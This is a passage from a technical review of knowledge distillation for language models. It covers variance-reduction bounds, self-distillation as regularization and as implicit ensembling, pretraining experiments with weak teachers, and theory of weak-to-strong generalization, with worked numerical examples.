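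Zheng and Yang (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*, object that this account doesn't explain why a training objective with lower variance should give a more accurate student. Menon and colleagues do prove that lower variance reduces an upper bound on the student's loss, but that doesn't guarantee that the loss itself is lower, and they acknowledge that their bound for imperfect teachers may be loose.

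### A bound for language models

Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, extended the analysis to next-token prediction, with small models as teachers of larger ones. The student trains on $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss on new text satisfies

$$R\;\le\;R_N^{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_t V_t}{N}\log\frac{|\Theta|}{\delta}}+\frac{2C}{3N}\log\frac{|\Theta|}{\delta}+\frac{4M\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(q_t,p_t^*)$$

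- $R_N^{\alpha}$ is the mixed loss that the student reached on its training text.
- The square root is the penalty for noise. $V_t$ limits how much the expected loss on a sequence typically changes (in mean square) when token $t$ is revealed, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of different models that training could have produced.
- The third term covers extreme cases. $C$ is the largest change that revealing one token can cause.
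- The last term is the penalty for the teacher's errors. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0.2 for the first teacher in the tea example and 0.5 for the second. $M$ is the highest loss possible on a single token.

At α = 0 the last term disappears, leaving a bound for ordinary pretraining. As α rises, the teacher's errors add more to the bound and the noise falls. For the last token of a sequence, the mean-square change shrinks by a factor of (1−α)². (The paper's appendix prints 1−α, but squaring the preceding line gives (1−α)².) If revealing one token barely changes the expected loss on the rest of the sequence, the noise penalty shrinks as the total number of tokens, $NT$, grows. In the worst case, it shrinks only as the number of sequences grows.

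The bound penalizes weak teachers more heavily than the two-token calculation because its penalty grows in proportion to α rather than α². A small α therefore no longer makes the penalty almost disappear. The bound is also far too large to use as a forecast. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, some token must have a probability of 1/128,256 or less, so $M$ is at least 11.8. With an average distance of 0.2 and α = 0.5, the last term alone is at least 4.7, while a model with a perplexity of 12.2 has a total loss of 2.5. The bound shows which quantities should matter, but not whether a particular teacher will help. It also treats the teacher as fixed independently of the student's training text, so a shared corpus is a problem here too.

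Rawat and colleagues conclude that a small teacher's errors across a whole corpus would cancel out the benefit of lower noise. They recommend distilling only in "easy" regions, where the teacher is close to the true distribution, and they used this idea to build a training schedule that drops the teacher early.

The teacher should help most where several continuations are plausible and its probabilities for them are roughly right, which is different from where the next token is easy to predict. Rawat and colleagues expect a small model to do well on easy tokens, where it gives the observed token a high probability. But when the next token is nearly certain, the observed token has little noise for a teacher to remove. If the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, $V$ is only 0.02, so even a perfect teacher would help little.

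### Noisy labels and weights above 1

The results so far assume that the teacher has not seen the student's labels. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) drops this assumption. The teacher is a linear model fitted to noisy labels with a penalty on large weights. The student is the same kind of model with the same penalty, but it is trained on a blend of the teacher's predictions and the same noisy labels. As α rises from 0 to 1, the student's variance still falls and its bias still grows. The best α also rises with the amount of noise.

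The best α can even be greater than 1. The weight on the labels, 1−α, is then negative, so training pushes the student away from them. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning".

Suppose that, along a single direction in the data, the penalty is strong enough that the teacher's prediction keeps half of the signal in the labels and half of the noise. The blended target then contains 1−α/2 of the original noise, which is all of it at α = 0, half at α = 1 and a fifth at α = 1.6. When α is above 1, the blend subtracts some of the labels. This removes noise that remains in the teacher's prediction, because the teacher's errors are partly copies of the labels' errors. (In the two-token formula, the best α exceeds 1 when κ is larger than $b^2$.) The subtraction also shrinks the signal, so too much of it increases the student's error. If the squared noise is nine times the squared signal, the student's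 error is 2.5 without distillation, 1.13 at α = 1 and 0.9 at the best weight, α = 1.6.

With only one direction, a stronger penalty on the weights would also reach 0.9 without a teacher. Das and Sanghavi prove that, in data with many directions, distillation can beat the best possible penalty, for example when the noise is large and most of the signal lies along the directions in which the data vary most. They also construct cases in which distillation adds nothing to a well-chosen penalty.

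For two-class problems with cross-entropy, they prove a more dramatic result under idealized conditions, including unlimited data and perfectly separable classes. In one setting, when 40% of the labels are flipped, the teacher is right on 60% of examples, and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions is right on all of them. The correctly labeled examples raise the probability the teacher gives to the true class of a mislabeled example, but not above 50%. Training the student on the teacher's predictions raises that probability again, this time above 50%.

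Das and Sanghavi trained the last layer of image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels. When they randomly replaced half of the labels in the Caltech-256 collection, the student beat its teacher by 5.2 percentage points at α = 0.5, 8.5 at α = 1 and 10.0 at α = 1.5. At α = 1, the gain fell to 2.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, and with clean labels the student was slightly worse than its teacher on all three collections they tried.

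Next-token targets are always statistically noisy, so distillation should have noise to reduce even on perfectly clean text. But unlike a corrupted label, which the student should ignore, an unusual next token is real evidence about the language, so weights above 1 are a poor fit for text. At α = 1.5, the target for the observed token is negative whenever the teacher gives it a probability below one third, and the student would learn to avoid rare words because they had occurred.

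### Noise in the optimizer

The training procedure also adds noise. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates vary around the direction that the full dataset would give. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) showed that distillation can remove some of this noise.

The blended target changes the student's gradient in a simple way. For a linear model with weights $x$, a teacher with weights $\theta$ and an example $i$,

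$$\text{distillation gradient}_i=\nabla f_i(x)-\alpha\,\nabla f_i(\theta)$$

The first part is the student's ordinary gradient. The second is the gradient the teacher would get on the same example if it were still training. The tea example from the first section shows the same arithmetic. Training on the text alone pushed the student's logit for *tea* by +0.335. Training on the same text would push the teacher's logit by 1 − 0.615 = +0.385. Subtracting half of the teacher's push from the student's leaves +0.142, which is the push from the blend at α = 0.5.

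An odd example disturbs the student's and teacher's gradients in similar ways, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the disturbance. SVRG, an established optimization method, does this deliberately, using an earlier copy of the model as the reference. It also adds back the reference model's average gradient over the full dataset, which keeps the updates correct on average. Distillation leaves out this correction, which is why its variance reduction is only partial. The teacher's average gradient isn't zero unless the teacher is already at the optimum, so subtracting it slightly biases the student's updates.

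With a constant learning rate γ, ordinary training approaches the optimum and then hovers at a distance set by the noise. Safaryan and colleagues prove that, at the best α, distillation replaces γ in the noise term with the smaller of γ and a quantity proportional to the teacher's excess loss (its loss minus the lowest achievable loss). A good teacher therefore lets the student settle closer to the optimum without slowing its training, while a poor one leaves the guarantee the same as for ordinary training. The best α is near 1 for an excellent teacher and near 0 for a bad one, which agrees with $V/(V+b^2)$.

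In experiments with linear classifiers, an ordinary teacher reduced the training loss most at an intermediate weight (0.4 on CIFAR-10), while a nearly optimal teacher reduced it more as the weight increased. The gradient formula is exact only for linear models. In a small neural network, it stayed well correlated with the true gradient, but less so at higher α.

This mechanism works even when the student and teacher share training data, and the cancellation depends on computing both gradients from the same batch. A teacher that has memorized its training set still can't help, because its gradient is zero on every example. The theorem concerns how closely the student approaches the optimum on its training data, so it can explain a lower training loss more directly than better predictions on new text. It also suggests that a weak teacher should stop being useful once the learning rate falls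 below the level set by the teacher's excess loss, because the guarantee is then no better than for ordinary training. This could happen late in pretraining, when most runs lower the learning rate.

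## Self-distillation as regularization and as ensembling

The argument from noisy targets is weakest for self-distillation, because a teacher trained on the student's own examples has learned some of their noise. Yet born-again networks usually beat their teachers. Researchers have proposed two explanations. Training on a model's own predictions may act as regularization by discarding patterns that are hard for the model to fit. The student may also combine what two networks learned from different random starts, much as an ensemble does.

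### Shrinking the same patterns repeatedly

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) works out the regularization account for kernel ridge regression, a classical way to fit a curve to noisy points. The method minimizes the squared error at the points plus $c$ times a penalty on, for example, how sharply the curve bends.

The solution has a simple form. The target values at the training points are a sum of fixed patterns, and each pattern has an eigenvalue λ. Patterns that the penalty treats as cheap, such as smooth ones, have large eigenvalues, while jagged ones have small eigenvalues. Fitting the curve multiplies the amount of each pattern by λ/(λ+c). In self-distillation at α = 1, the fitted values replace the labels as targets, so the next fit multiplies each pattern by its factor again. After $n$ fits, the share of a pattern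 that survives is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+c}\right)^{n}$$

With eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 and a penalty of c = 1, the shares are:

| | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| One round of self-distillation | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| Two rounds | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.00075 |
| A single fit with c = 7 | 0.59 | 0.125 | 0.014 |

The last row shows how self-distillation differs from a single fit with a stronger penalty. A penalty of 7 shrinks the middle pattern as much as two rounds of distillation do, but it removes more of the strongest pattern and leaves nearly 19 times as much of the weakest. However large c becomes, a single fit never keeps more than 100 times as much of the λ = 10 pattern as of the λ = 0.1 pattern, because 100 is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Two rounds of distillation keep 1,000 times as much. Mobahi and colleagues show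 that repeated distillation is equivalent to one ordinary fit with a different kernel, whose eigenvalues in this example would be 3.02, 0.143 and 0.00075.

Whether this helps depends on which patterns contain the signal. Suppose the truth consists only of the λ = 10 pattern, in an amount of 3, and each of the three patterns has noise with a variance of 1. The raw labels then have an expected squared error of 3. The first fit reduces it to 1.16, and one round of self-distillation reduces it to 1.02. A single fit with the best penalty, c ≈ 1.9, reduces it only to 1.06. But a second round of self-distillation raises the error to 1.14 and a third raises it to 1.37, because there is hardly any noise left to remove and each round still shrinks the signal.

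Mobahi and colleagues analyze a version that fixes how much training error the curve may have, instead of fixing c, and chooses the smoothest curve within that limit. The targets shrink every round until a flat line at zero is within the limit, and the solution collapses to that line. In their example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits. The early rounds improved the curve before the later ones flattened it too much.

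They then ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on image networks. Test accuracy rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined, as the theory predicts. Early stopping did not reproduce the effect, since new networks stopped at the same training loss as the distilled ones had different test accuracy. However, these were the weakly trained networks that Pham and colleagues criticized, and poorly regularized networks benefit most from extra regularization.

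### What the true labels change

The collapse to zero happens because the labels drop out after the first fit. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, kept them in the loss at every round. Each new target is then a blend of the labels and the previous model's predictions, so every round brings back some of what the earlier ones removed. (Their α is the weight on the labels. Here it is still the weight on the teacher.)

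They prove that infinitely many rounds at a fixed α below 1 give the same solution as a single fit with the penalty raised from c to

$$\frac{c}{1-\alpha}$$

At α = 0.5, repeated self-distillation raises the example's penalty from 1 toward 2, and the surviving shares settle at 0.83, 0.33 and 0.048 instead of falling to zero. After the first round they are already 0.87, 0.375 and 0.050. At α = 0.2, even unlimited rounds raise the penalty by only a quarter. If language models behaved like kernel regression, the low mixing weights that suit a weak teacher would add very little of this regularization.

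Borup and Andersen also derive a formula for the best α at each round, using held-out data. The best value can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, as it did in Das and Sanghavi's analysis of noisy labels. On noisy points from a sine wave, further rounds barely changed the curve after one round at the best α. They adapted the formula to a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, where it worked about as well as the best fixed weight from a search over ten values.

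These results are exact for squared loss and for models with fixed features, which learn only how to weight a given set of patterns. Neural networks also learn the features themselves, and this difference seems to matter. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) ran 13 comparisons of self-distillation with fixed-feature models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the student did better in only three. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the students, because each had to beat the best of ten ordinary models. But all six neural networks they tested improved on both datasets, by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100. Shrinkage therefore can't be the whole explanation for neural networks, since it seldom helped the models for which the theory is exact.

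### A different amount of smoothing for each example

Zhang and Sabuncu describe the regularization in another way, which applies directly to classifiers that output probabilities. They treat the teacher's prediction as a Bayesian prior, a belief about the answer held before seeing the label. This type of prior works like imaginary observations added to the real one.

In the tea example, the document provides one real observation of *tea*. At α = 0.5, the teacher adds one imaginary observation, divided among the tokens according to its probabilities, and the average of the two is the blended target from the first section. Label smoothing also adds an imaginary observation, but divides it evenly over the vocabulary in every context. The teacher's division is instance-specific. After "the United States of", nearly all of the imaginary observation would go to *America*, and after "my favorite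 color is", it would be divided among many colors.

Zhang and Sabuncu compared self-distillation with label smoothing. To make them equally strong on average, they chose the teacher's temperature so that the correct class had an average target probability of about 0.85 under both methods. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison across three image datasets and two types of network, with five runs each.

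They also varied the smoothing without a separate teacher. Their method ranks the images in each batch by how confident a running average of the network is, and smooths the labels of the less certain images more. The wrong classes all get equal probability, so the targets contain no information about which classes are similar. This beat ordinary label smoothing in all but one experiment, though it usually did less well than self-distillation. Varying the amount of smoothing is therefore useful in itself, and a trained teacher seems to add more. They did not tune the settings for any of the methods, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

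### Two networks that learn different features

Allen-Zhu and Li explain self-distillation as a hidden form of ensembling. They start from what they call multi-view data, in which any one of several features is enough to identify a class.

Suppose a network must recognize cars, and either wheels or headlights are enough to identify one. Both are visible in 80% of the photographs, only the wheels in 10%, and only the headlights in 10%. Two networks with different random starting weights train on the same photographs. Network A happens to learn wheels first, and network B learns headlights.

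| Car photographs in the test set | Share | Network A (wheels) | Network B (headlights) | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and headlights visible | 80% | right | right | right |
| Only wheels visible | 10% | right | wrong | right |
| Only headlights visible | 10% | wrong | right | right |

Network A could represent both wheels and headlights, but it learns little about headlights when trained on labels. Once it recognizes wheels, it classifies 90% of the training photographs confidently, and they no longer produce much gradient. The other 10% are too few for it to learn headlights from, so it memorizes them by their accidental details. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new photographs.

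An ensemble's soft targets can teach a student features that a single network may miss. For example, some car photographs show headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes. A network that recognizes cats only by their ears gives such a picture no probability of being a cat, but an ensemble that has learned both eyes and ears gives it a small one. To match that probability, a student must learn to detect cats' eyes, even though it already classifies the photograph correctly as a car. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, dark knowledge consists of this information about additional features in the soft targets.

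In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network that has learned one feature per class. Matching its probabilities makes the student learn the same feature. The student's own random start also leads it to the other feature about half the time. In the car example, the student therefore misses one of the two features only when both starts lead to the same one. Averaged over many classes, its error would be 5%, compared with 10% for the teacher and 0% for a large ensemble.

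Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks on artificial data with two features per class. A single network's error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ measures how often a feature is missing. A self-distilled student's error is at most 0.26μ, and the error of a large enough ensemble, or of a student distilled from it, is at most 0.01μ.

Their experiments are consistent with parts of this explanation. A 34-layer network scored 71.7% on CIFAR-100, and an average of ten such networks scored 76.9%. A student distilled from the ten scored 73.7%, barely more than a self-distilled student's 73.1%. Training all ten as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size. They also trained networks on just an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of an existing network. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9% for single networks of one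 type, but only from 82.6% to 82.2% for their ensembles. This suggests that the channels contain many overlapping sets of features and that different networks use different sets.

### Doubts about the multi-view argument

If each student adds the features from its own random start, a second round of distillation should add more. In the car example, the error would halve again, to 2.5%. But Pham and colleagues found no consistent gain after the first round, and they concluded that the multi-view argument may not be sufficient. They also found evidence for the argument, since the student of an ensemble became more accurate as they enlarged the ensemble from two networks to nine.

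They propose that self-distillation works by leading the student to a flatter minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Networks in flatter regions often do better on new data. On CIFAR-10, first-round students were in flatter regions than their teachers, but flatness did not change steadily in later rounds. Accuracy followed the same pattern.

But their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, don't fit this pattern. The first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% compared with 95.2%), yet its minimum was slightly sharper on both measures. The second student had by far the flattest minimum of the four networks but was less accurate than the first. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization were more accurate than distilled students in most configurations, though their minima were sharper. Flatter minima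 may therefore accompany the benefit of self-distillation without causing it.

The multi-view argument also has a problem specific to language models. It requires a network to fit its training examples so well that they stop producing gradient. A model trained on each document once never gets close to this, since even a perfect model could not predict every next token. The argument is more plausible for a model trained for many epochs on a small corpus.

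### The objection that copying adds no information

One argument against all self-distillation uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. By this argument, a student trained only on its teacher's predictions can have no more information about language than the teacher has, and may have less.

The inequality holds, but it limits information, not the quality of predictions. In the kernel example, the first fit multiplies each pattern by a known positive number. Dividing by those numbers recovers the labels, so the fitted values contain exactly the same information as the labels, yet their error is 1.16 instead of 3. The next round improves the predictions again, also without adding information. Training on labels usually leaves some of the information in the data unused or badly used, and the inequality doesn't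 prevent a second model from using it better.

The student usually has other inputs too. Its loss often includes the real text, so the text, rather than the teacher, limits what it can learn. Its own random initialization contains no information about language but can lead it to use different parts of the text. The teacher can also give predictions for inputs that never occur in the training text. These predictions still derive from the old data, but the student can learn from them how the teacher generalizes, which the teacher's predictions on the training text show only in part.

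### Self-distillation with 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested self-distillation on language models when text is scarce but compute is plentiful, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, repeated as often as was useful.

Ordinary settings led to overfitting on so little text, and the best loss was about 3.75. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero during training, helped considerably. Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text together, and reached a loss of 3.57 with a 300-million-parameter model. They estimated from models of four sizes that an infinitely large one would reach 3.43.

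They did not use logit distillation. The teacher wrote new text, starting from nothing and sampling each token at a temperature of 1, and a fresh student trained on a mixture of this text and the real text with the plain language modeling loss. Their main results were:

| Model | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary 300M model | 3.57 |
| Self-distilled 300M student | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight 300M models | 3.32 |
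| 300M student of that ensemble | 3.36 |

The self-distilled student matched the estimate for an infinitely large ordinary model. Its improvement of 0.14 is far larger than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was about 0.008. The student distilled from the ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters.

The teacher behind the 3.43 student had a loss of 3.71. Kim and colleagues had trained it with settings that suit members of an ensemble, with more passes over the data and less weight decay. When they used the best ordinary model as the teacher instead, which had a loss of 3.57, the student reached 3.44. The clearly worse teacher was therefore just as useful as a better one of the same size.

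Real text was essential. The student of the 3.71 teacher reached 3.44 when trained on equal amounts of real and generated text, but only 4.07, much worse than its teacher, when trained on the same total number of tokens with no real text. This is roughly what we would expect from the data processing argument when the teacher is the student's only source.

These experiments give some support to both explanations of self-distillation. The best weight decay for the self-distilled student was 0.1, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary model, so the generated text apparently provided much of the regularization. But Kim and colleagues had already tuned the ordinary model's weight decay, and the student still beat that model by a wide margin, so stronger weight decay is not a substitute for whatever regularization the generated text provides.

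They point to Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that a self-distilled student acts as a hidden ensemble of teacher and student, and a rough calculation from their own scaling results agrees with it. As ensembles of the best ordinary models grow, their loss approaches 3.34, and the remaining gap is roughly 0.23 divided by the number of members. An ensemble of two should therefore reach about 3.46, close to the self-distilled student's 3.43. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the student also trained on about four times as many tokens as the ordinary model, counting repeats and generated text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the random starting weights decide what each network learns, but in these experiments, changing only the order of the training data produced most of the benefit of an ensemble, and slightly more than changing only the starting weights.

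It is unclear how much of this carries over to logit distillation. A token sampled from the teacher's distribution pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as the full distribution would. But the contexts are new because the teacher wrote them, so generated text may avoid some of the memorization problem that logit distillation would face on the original 200 million tokens, which the teacher had read at least 16 times.

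### Asking the teacher about altered text

Logit distillation can also use new inputs without any generated text. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered the training text early in pretraining and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the altered text. They used ordinary distillation for the rest of training. Their teachers were larger than their students (1.7 billion parameters to 135 million in one pair, 1.5 billion to 500 million in another), so the experiments concern the value of new inputs rather than self-distillation.

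They altered the text in three ways: adding small random amounts of other tokens to each token's input vector, mixing two documents position by position, and merging each pair of neighboring tokens into a single input. Merging worked best. It lowered the smaller student's final loss by 0.025 and the larger student's by 0.020 when used for the first 30% of training. For comparison, ordinary distillation lowered the smaller student's loss by only 0.017 relative to training on text alone.

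Several controls indicate that the gain came from the teacher's predictions on unfamiliar inputs:

- Without a teacher, random noise in the input helped by just 0.003, and merged tokens made the model 0.03 worse.
- With noise in the teacher's input alone, the student kept about 90% of the gain. With noise in the student's input alone, it kept about a third.
- Noise makes the teacher less certain, but making its ordinary predictions equally uncertain, by temperature or label smoothing, helped by at most 0.003.
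- Replacing the teacher with a weaker model for the first half of training, on unaltered text, left the result within 0.003 of ordinary distillation.

In the third control, softer targets on the same text did almost nothing, which is evidence against explaining this gain as smoothing. In a further test, averaging the teacher's predictions over four random draws of noise helped less than using one draw, even though the average target is the same. Cai and colleagues suggest that variation between draws keeps the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. However, the differences in that test were about as small as those between seeds.

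They also repeated the experiment with scarce text. The smaller student trained on 262 million tokens 16 times, for the same total of 4.2 billion tokens as before. The table compares its final loss with that of students trained without repeated tokens. The repeated-text results use a weight decay of 1.0, the best setting for ordinary distillation, and come from the first seed where two were run.

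| Training method | New text throughout | Same text 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 3.154 | 3.230 |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.137 | 3.168 |
| Distillation with noise in the input | 3.118 | 3.145 |

Noise helped about as much with repeated text as with new text, but in plain training on repeated text it improved the loss by only 0.008. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited by Cai and colleagues, improved plain training on limited data by replacing a random 15% of the input tokens. Cai and colleagues tried this within distillation, without repeating any text. It improved the loss by 0.013 when they altered only the student's input, but by just 0.003 when they altered the teacher's as well. Replacing tokens in the teacher's input makes it predict the continuation of a different text, whereas adding noise leaves the original tokens in place.

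Ordinary distillation helped much more when text was scarce (0.061 with repeated text, compared with 0.017 with new text). Regularization probably accounts for some of the difference, because a model that reads the same tokens 16 times has more opportunity to overfit. But the teacher was a public model that had trained on far more than the student's 262 million tokens, so some of the extra benefit probably came from text the student never saw. A same-size teacher trained only on the student's text could not provide that part of the benefit.

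## When a strong student cannot copy a weak teacher's mistakes

The students so far began with random weights, but in weak-to-strong generalization the student is already a capable pretrained model. A smaller model labels examples of a task, and the larger student trained on those labels ends up better at the task than the smaller model. The usual explanation is that the labels only need to show the student which task to perform, and it performs that task with knowledge from its own pretraining.

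A student in pretraining starts without such knowledge, and the text already specifies its task, predicting the next token. Success in the weak-to-strong setting is therefore not direct evidence that a weak teacher helps in pretraining. But in both settings we need to explain why a model trained to match a teacher doesn't also learn the teacher's mistakes, and the weak-to-strong literature has some exact answers.

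### Drawing out what the student knows

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the experiment as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task they trained three models:

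1. The weak supervisor is a small model finetuned on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. The strong student is a large model finetuned only on the supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is a copy of the large model finetuned on correct labels.

The main measure is how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student recovers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time and recover none of it.

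| Task | Gap recovered with plain finetuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
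| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra language-model training on the conversations added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no, so the student can disagree with its supervisor. When the student was small, this loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

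EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with public models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. Having the student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels, gave no consistent benefit. Using the student's internal activations to find and discard the most suspicious labels did worse than plain finetuning. The confidence loss did better than plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI suggests that plain finetuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The two models were also much closer in size than the pairs for which the confidence loss had worked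 best.

Burns and colleagues found other signs that the student already had the knowledge. On many benchmarks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after finetuning. The pretraining text probably contained similar questions, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. But that can't fully explain why weak supervision works, because an old image classifier also successfully supervised a stronger vision model pretrained without class labels.

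If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, a student with little pretraining should fail to beat its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 from another, with 1-billion-parameter supervisors. The earliest checkpoints didn't beat their supervisors, but later ones did, and the improvement eventually leveled off. However, the researchers trained only a final linear layer on top of each frozen checkpoint, so the students could use only features that pretraining had already produced. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor can draw out only knowledge the student already has, but it didn't test whether the supervisor could have taught the early checkpoints something if all their weights had been trained.

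### The projection theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the student must do at least as well as its teacher, and they give a minimum for the gain. Think of each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the models' predictions. The theorem has three premises:

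- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The set contains the truth, $f$.
- Training finds the point $s$ in the set that is closest to the teacher, $g$. This point is called the projection of $g$ onto the set.

The student's error is then at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two:

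$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-\|s-g\|^2$$

For the proof, consider moving from $s$ a fraction $t$ of the way toward $f$. By convexity, the student could have learned this function too. Since $s$ is the closest point to $g$, the move can't bring the student closer to the teacher:

$$\|s+t(f-s)-g\|^2\ge\|s-g\|^2$$

Expanding the left side gives $2t\,(f-s)\cdot(s-g)+t^2\|f-s\|^2\ge 0$. Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $(f-s)\cdot(s-g)\ge 0$. The result follows from

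$$\|f-g\|^2=\|f-s\|^2+\|s-g\|^2+2\,(f-s)\cdot(s-g)\;\ge\;\|f-s\|^2+\|s-g\|^2$$

Now let the points have two coordinates, and suppose the student can learn only points on the horizontal axis. The truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is at (0.8, 0.5), so the teacher's squared error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. The student learns the point on the axis closest to the teacher, (0.8, 0), where the squared error is 0.04. It keeps all of the teacher's horizontal error but none of the vertical error, which it cannot represent.

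| Truth | Teacher | Teacher's error | Student | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.29 | (0.8, 0) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.29 | (0.5, 0) | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.08 | (0.8, 0) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The teachers in the first two rows are equally accurate, but one produces a much better student. Li and Cai (2026, *Accuracy Is Not Value*) study this case, in which training is an exact projection onto a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. They show that how good a student will be depends on how much of the teacher's error the student can represent, so the teacher's error alone doesn't determine the student's quality.

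In the third row, the truth is off the axis, which breaks the second premise, and the student is worse than its teacher. Li and Cai's exact formula gives the gain as the part of the teacher's error that the student can't represent (0.2² = 0.04) minus the error the student would have even with correct labels (0.3² = 0.09). The disagreement is still 0.25, so a student can disagree strongly with its teacher and be less accurate.

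Charikar and colleagues used tiny transformers to supervise a much larger pretrained one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student's gain over its teacher closely tracked the disagreement between the two. They also swapped the roles of small and large networks on artificial data, and the disagreement then matched how much *worse* the student was than its teacher. When pretraining data were scarce, the smaller network was effectively the strong model because it learned better features.

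### Mistakes that cost extra to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the effect for classifiers without using geometry. The teacher can be as simple as a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". This rule mislabels "an incredible waste of time" as positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" as negative.

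Suppose the teacher is a rule that labels a review by which of two words it contains, and it correctly labels eight out of ten negative reviews that mean roughly the same thing. A student that understands the sentences will tend to give all ten the same label. It would disagree with the teacher twice if it called them all negative and eight times if it called them all positive, so training it to match the teacher leads it to the correct answer. The student can also classify similar reviews that contain neither word, which the rule doesn't label.

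The general result requires that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors and that the student usually labels neighbors the same way, so much depends on the student. A student that only counts words can separate the ten reviews by a single word, so it can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing more. But a simple classifier built on a pretrained sentence model did better than the rule.

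This argument doesn't apply to systematic mistakes. If the rule had mislabeled eight of the ten reviews, the student would have learned to mislabel all ten. A small language model probably makes both kinds of mistake. Its errors on individual contexts may be too irregular for a student to copy easily, but if it assigns too little probability to a rare construction everywhere, the student can't correct that error from similar contexts.

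### From squared error to cross-entropy

The projection theorem only partly carries over to cross-entropy, the loss language models train on. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) prove a version in which the student's cross-entropy on the truth falls by at least its KL divergence from the teacher. However, their student has to minimize the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, which is weighted by the student's probabilities. Logit distillation normally minimizes forward KL, and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) confirms that this type of proof doesn't extend directly to it.

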